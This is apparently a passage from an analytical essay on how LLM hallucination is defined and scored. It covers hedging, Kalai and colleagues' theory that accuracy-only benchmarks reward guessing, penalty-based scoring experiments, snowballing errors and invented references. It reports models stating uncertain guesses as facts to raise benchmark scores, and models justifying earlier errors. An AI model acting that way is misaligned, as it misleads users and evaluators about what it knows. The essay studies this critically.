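These experiments support the objection that a hedged falsehood can still do harm. Yona and colleagues don't deny this, but they claim that hedging makes errors less harmful, and the medical study supports this claim. Compared with hedging, stating an error firmly misleads more people, and withholding answers loses correct information. Their reply is weakest when the reader can't check the answer and a mistake would be serious. Declining to answer may then be better than giving an answer qualified with "possibly".

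If "hallucination" meant an error stated without a hedge, a model could avoid hallucinating by beginning every sentence with "possibly". Yona and colleagues reply that uniform hedging gives readers no signal, and that a hedge has to reflect the model's confidence in that particular answer. With this requirement, a model can't avoid hallucinating by hedging everything, but the definition is harder to apply. Whether a false claim is a hallucination now depends on whether its hedge was appropriate, which a reader can't tell from a single answer.

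Most participants in the medical study thought the system hedged because it couldn't find or understand an answer, but a few suspected it was being evasive to protect its credibility or avoid liability. In Brandom's terms, a speaker who hedges everything commits to very little that anyone could ask them to defend.

A related complaint is that the new definition lowers the hallucination rate without removing any falsehoods. When Ji and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B to sound less sure, its rate of firmly stated errors fell by 13.5 percentage points, but its total error rate fell by only about 5 points.

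Yona and colleagues answer that hedging should complement efforts to give models more knowledge, which companies already have strong reasons to pursue. That is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't prevent a misleading comparison between an old rate that counts all errors and a new one that counts only errors stated firmly. Publishing both rates would prevent this.

Users may prefer firm answers. First-person hedges lowered participants' wish to use the medical system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while general hedges had no significant effect. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't cover creative writing, and that a model can mark one doubtful date or line of code without hedging the whole answer. The preference also doesn't show that firm answers serve users better, since first-person hedges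 improved participants' accuracy the most.

The hardest case is a falsehood that the model always repeats, such as the solvarine claim, because its firm wording matches the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. They still count these errors as hallucinations because the claims are false and confident. Even perfectly faithful hedging, their remedy, would therefore not prevent every error they define as a hallucination.

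This limitation may become more important as models improve. Kelly and colleagues found that most of the best models' remaining failures persisted across repeated attempts, though the prompts mostly tested skills such as visual perception. If factual errors also persist, with the same wrong answer each time, models will have no internal uncertainty to express for a growing share of them.

### The argument for counting every false claim

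The broader definition is easier to apply because it requires only a reliable source, such as a reference work that shows whether Wrede supervised Korvath. Judging whether "possibly" was a suitable hedge also requires evaluators to collect repeated answers, assess how much confidence the wording expresses and agree on how large a mismatch to tolerate. Laboratories that handle these steps differently could agree on every fact and still report different hallucination rates.

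Readers also interpret hedges differently, as the survey of probability phrases showed. Two readers might disagree about whether an error introduced with "we believe" is overconfident, even though the claim is false however they interpret the hedge.

Models also drop hedges when they rewrite a text, as Du, Lu and Qu found with clinical documents. A program that extracts "Korvath, supervisor, Wrede" for a database may drop the "possibly" too. Later users then see a firm falsehood, although the first model hedged it. It therefore makes sense for a company that feeds one model's output into another to count the first model's falsehood even if it is hedged.

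A false claim seems defective even when the speaker had excellent reasons for it. One explanation, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an assertion purports to describe the world as it is, so a false one fails at its aim. Good reasons excuse the speaker without making the claim less defective. On this view, "hallucination" should name the defect in the output, and a hedge affects only how much blame the speaker deserves.

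The broad definition gives strange results when an answer offers alternatives. Suppose a patient has one disease and a model lists three possible causes of the symptoms, including the right one. If a checker removes the hedges, two of the three claims are false, so this careful list has a hallucination rate of 67%, while a firm guess at a single disease has a rate of 0% or 100%. Doctors routinely write such lists, and people don't usually regard the diseases later ruled out as fabrications. A checker could avoid this problem by treating the list as one claim that the cause is among the three, but it would then be taking into account the hedge that the broad definition ignores.

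The broad definition also gives "possibly Jonas Wrede" and "certainly Jonas Wrede" the same score. This is appropriate for a database that stores only names, but the medical study suggests that the difference in wording matters for a person reading the answer.

### How the definitions classify the five claims

The last column below compares each claim's wording with the model's own confidence.

| | Claim | Any false claim counts | Only confident errors count | Error of commitment? |
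|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Born in Graz | No | No | No |
| 2 | Doctorate in 1921 | No | No | Yes, too strong |
| 3 | Medal in 1934 | Hallucination | Hallucination | Yes, too strong |
| 4 | Supervisor possibly Jonas Wrede | Hallucination | No | No |
| 5 | First to isolate solvarine | Hallucination | Hallucination | No |

The two definitions disagree only about claim 4. Neither counts the lucky guess in claim 2 as a hallucination, because it is true, though Grice, Williamson and Brandom would all fault it. So even if "hallucination" is limited to confident errors, a claim's strength matters only when the claim is false. An evaluation could report three false claims, two of them firm, and two claims worded too strongly. That would include the lucky guess and let readers apply either definition.

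## Why do models state guesses as facts, and does changing the scoring help?

A test that counts only right answers gives the same mark to a false answer stated firmly, a false answer stated with hedging, and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests are a large part of why models guess. In their account, learning to imitate text leaves a model with errors that clean data can't remove, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. OpenAI published a first version of this argument in September 2025, comparing models to students who write "September 30" in an exam instead of "Sometime in autumn". The article that followed in *Nature* in April 2026 tests a remedy on four models.

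### Writing valid text is harder than recognising it

The mathematical part concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Anyone who had a model that wrote only valid text could use it to tell valid text from errors. So if the training data don't contain enough information to tell them apart, a model trained on those data will write errors too. Kalai and colleagues make this precise with an imaginary quiz:

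1. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones (V) and errors (E). "I don't know" counts as valid.
2. Fill half of the quiz with text from the source that supplies the training data, and half with errors picked at random.
3. Mark a text as valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Mark it as an error otherwise.
4. Count the share of the quiz that this procedure gets wrong.

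The theorem links this share to the errors the model writes:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (share of the quiz misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is the difference between the model's total probability for all texts marked as valid and their total probability in the training source.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake in the quiz separately. An error marked as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Valid texts marked as errors make up half as much of the quiz as of the training source. If δ is small, the texts marked as errors have about the same total probability in the model's writing as in the source. The model writes each valid text in that group with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, and errors contribute the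 rest.

Suppose the training data don't include Edda Korvath's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure marks every date as an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the quiz, so the procedure's error rate is 0.5. With δ at 0, the theorem puts the model's error rate at 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 or higher, which is at least 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

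A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the source always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a text that the source never contains, so δ equals 1 and the bound drops below zero. The theorem therefore shows that hallucination is unavoidable only for models that imitate their training text closely enough to keep δ small. Pretraining encourages this, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

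Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, though the model doesn't state its confidence. Later training can break this calibration, and they think it should. They also assume that the training data contain no errors, so the errors in real data should make the problem worse. The bound is uninformative when there are few ways to be wrong. For example, |V|/|E| is 1 for a question with one right and one wrong answer. They prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

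### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning uses an estimator devised by Alan Turing. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 times. Eighty mentions concern famous people who come up repeatedly, and the other 20 each concern a different person who never comes up again. The share of one-off mentions, here 20%, estimates the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new. If users' questions follow the same pattern as the text, about one in five will concern a person whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text will give a date anyway, and that date will almost always be wrong. The model may well remember the 20 birthdays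 it saw once, but the estimate uses them only to gauge how many others are missing.

The full bound has correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of one-off facts and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ at 0, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, while a hundred million guarantee 18.0%. "At least 20%" is therefore the limit for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some model with δ at 0 achieves nearly this rate, so nobody can raise the bound much. They report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the relationship.

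Other errors occur because a model's design leaves out information it needs. A trigram model, the kind common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it has only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". It must be wrong at least half the time across the two prompts, however much training text it has. Modern models have a milder version of this problem with spelling, because they process tokens rather than letters. In OpenAI's test, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, in all ten attempts.

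Invented references probably belong with these errors. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training data and few should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, better models could stop inventing references without seeing more references in training.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

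Many of the methods companies use to train models after pretraining reduce hallucinations. Companies then compare models mostly by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a model picks a year at random from the 1930s for Korvath's medal, its expected score is 0.1 points, while "I don't know" gets 0.

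Two OpenAI models show how this can mislead. Kalai and colleagues ran both on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Right when told to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. The last row comes from a second run, in which the prompt said that only right answers counted and asked for a best guess. GPT-5-mini then did slightly better, so its lower accuracy in the first run reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

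Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading scale may favour a guess. It gives 5 or 6 points out of 10 to a fair answer that contains hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, which is how a grader might see "I don't know". Humanity's Last Exam, another of the ten, also measures calibration, but this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gets everything wrong with a stated confidence of 0% is perfectly calibrated.

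### How large should the penalty be?

The traditional remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). The table applies this to the year of Korvath's doctorate, taking the model's intrinsic confidence of 0.4 as its chance of being right.

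| Penalty L | Answer only if p is above | Expected score for "1921" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.1 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | Abstain |

Giving partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns 0.75, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be correct.

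No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, because a mistake about an acronym does little harm, while a mistake about an elevator's weight limit may be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the question itself. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. A good score across several penalties shows that the model can adapt its answers to the stated scoring.

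Neither a penalty nor an open rubric helps with errors the model makes with full confidence, such as the solvarine claim. At that confidence, the model's expected score for the claim would be a full point whatever the penalty, so it would still make the claim and lose L points.

### The experiment on four models

Kalai and colleagues next asked whether the choice of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used a simple consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the model gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

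They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions in February 2026. Each cell below gives the result without the check, then with it. The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The share of wrong answers is the share of right answers minus the net score when the penalty was unstated, so it may be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
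|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude, which already abstained on about a third of the questions. But it lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every score, whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty. Most of the remaining errors are ones the model made twice, though a lenient consistency judge could have missed some disagreements.

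Stating the penalty helped even without the check. Explaining the scoring raised Grok 4's net score from 0.02 to 0.22, which is the best evidence in the study that models can adjust how much they guess. But they didn't adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by always answering "I don't know".

The reported benefit of the check when errors carry no penalty comes from a different method. With a stated penalty of 0, the instructions told the models never to abstain, so the researchers used a method that picks the better of two answers. It raised accuracy by one or two points. A developer who wants the highest accuracy still has no reason to adopt a method that abstains.

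The experiment changed only prompts and scores. Nobody trained a model under the new scoring, so the study shows that a penalty would favour more cautious systems, but it doesn't show how much hallucination would fall if leaderboards adopted the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Users rarely state how serious a mistake would be, so tests without stated penalties are closer to real use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no category for hedged answers. "Possibly Jonas Wrede" would have to count as a wrong answer or an abstention, and training on such scores would do little to teach a model to hedge well.

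### When one false claim leads to another

A guess can also cause further errors in the same answer, which Muru Zhang and colleagues named "hallucination snowballing" in 2023. A model makes a mistake early and then fluently justifies it, although it could identify the falsehood if given it separately. For example, a model that has written that Korvath won her medal in 1934 might add that she won it for a paper published in 1933.

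Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, objects that Kalai and colleagues treat hallucination as a gap in knowledge. According to Chakrabarti, this account doesn't explain why models invent details around facts they know or why one invention makes the next more likely, and it doesn't predict that the second effect would grow with model size. The objection is fair, but it doesn't contradict the theorems, which give a minimum error rate and so allow for other causes of error. Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors that come from poor models rather than missing knowledge.

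Chakrabarti measured snowballing by having 11 open-weight models write long answers and having Claude check each claim with web search. The table gives results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of 401 open-ended topics. The last column combines the two columns before it and is approximate because those two come from different statistical fits.

| Parameters | Claims supported overall | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end |
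|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.1% | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.7% | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 59.3% | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 65.0% | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 68.7% | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 75.2% | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The largest model makes the fewest unsupported claims at the start of an answer, at the end and overall. Its rate more than doubles during an answer, partly because it starts so low. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but this is true only of the relative rise in unsupported claims.

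The same caution applies to chains of errors. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. But the larger model made fewer unsupported claims in both situations. The rate fell from 74% to 29% after a supported claim, which implies that it fell from about 80% to 50% after an unsupported one. In bigger models, one unsupported claim does seem to raise the chance of another by more, about 21 percentage points instead of 6.

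Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure subject, so they could fail together without one causing the other. To test for causation, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model from the same family, the oracle, alongside the model being tested. Whenever their predictions diverged past a threshold, the software reduced the probability of tokens on which they disagreed unusually strongly, while holding their average disagreement constant. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. Holding the average constant is meant to rule out that the oracle simply supplied missing facts. I am less sure that it does, since the oracle's knowledge still determines which tokens lose probability.

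Snowballing can make errors harder to detect because, after the first mistake, a model's wording may be confident and its measured uncertainty low. In the four smallest Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first claim in the run. There were also almost four times as many of these later claims as first claims (10,900 against 2,858).

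A model's own probabilities can hide the problem. Suppose a model gives 1934 and 1938 a probability of 0.5 each. Its entropy is 0.69 whether a better-informed model would also split evenly or would put 0.9 on 1938, so telling these cases apart requires a comparison with something outside the model. Chakrabarti didn't run a full comparison of detectors. All the models ran without reasoning, so these figures may not hold for current chatbots.

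### Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately

Some evaluators have already changed their scoring. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its publisher, the testing company Artificial Analysis, runs it without tools, so models must rely on what they learned in training. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three measures:

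accuracy = right answers / all questions

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so a knowledgeable model can have a very bad rate. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Of every 100 questions, it got 54 right, got about 40 wrong, and gave no full answer to about 6. The 88% applies only to the 46 questions it didn't get right, not to all its answers.

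The next table compares it with the current leader and with a hypothetical model that can answer few questions correctly but usually abstains instead of guessing. The wrong-answer figures for the two real models are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | About 40 | About 6 | 13 | 88% |
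| Claude Fable 5.2, highest effort | 79 | About 12 | About 9 | 67 | About 57% |
| Invented cautious model | 10 | 7 | 83 | 3 | 8% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy and the best net score, but when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, though its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters. It presumably achieves this rate in much the same way as the invented model. A reader choosing a model should look at accuracy and the hallucination rate together, or at the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

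Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote that the leading models scored only slightly above 0. Days later, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that 4 of 40 models scored above 0, led by Gemini 3 Pro at 13. The best score is now 67, although Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, lowering most models' scores.

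Google's models have also begun to abstain much more often when they lack the answer. The rate at which they guessed instead of abstaining fell from 88% to 4% within about a year, though on somewhat different questions. Stating guesses as facts is therefore not a fixed property of language models. It is unclear whether the new scoring caused the change, because companies don't publish enough about their training and models have also gained much more knowledge.

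### Does the new scoring reach the main leaderboards?

Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests have little influence and that the main benchmarks need to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* partly makes this change. In the company's headline index, AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. Other parts of the index, such as 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, still reward only right answers.

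This formula can lower a very accurate model's score when the model answers a question correctly instead of abstaining. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21), or 10.04 index points, from the two components. If it correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise to 80%. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 12/21 to 12/20, because the same number of errors would be divided by a smaller number of questions it didn't answer correctly. The total would fall to 10.00.

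The net score doesn't have this flaw. It rises by one point for each extra right answer per hundred questions, and it makes guessing worthwhile for every model when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. It seems the better choice for a headline index.

A harsher approach gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. The rule suits legal documents, where a single invented case can do serious damage, but it doesn't reward a model for flagging what it doesn't know.

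### Have models stopped inventing references?

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, to see how long published findings stay true. One was Walters and Wilder's 2023 finding that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews didn't exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, but some other models still invented them.

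Queen and Zou class this finding as "expired", meaning the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, up to 11% could still be fake. They class two related problems, hallucinations on niche subjects and invented software package names, as weakened but still present.

The prompts also matter. On the deliberately hard research questions in HalluHard, two leading models from late 2025 gave wrong or untraceable references for more than a quarter of their claims when they couldn't search the web. The Stanford result is good evidence that newer models have largely stopped inventing references in ordinary literature reviews, but weaker evidence about obscure subjects.

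The drop fits the explanation that models invent references because they poorly store facts they have seen many times. But even a larger or better-designed model can't know a birthday that appears nowhere in its training data unless it searches for it.

Fake references from earlier models are already in the scientific literature. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 were invented. Invented references were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams and early-career authors. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them.
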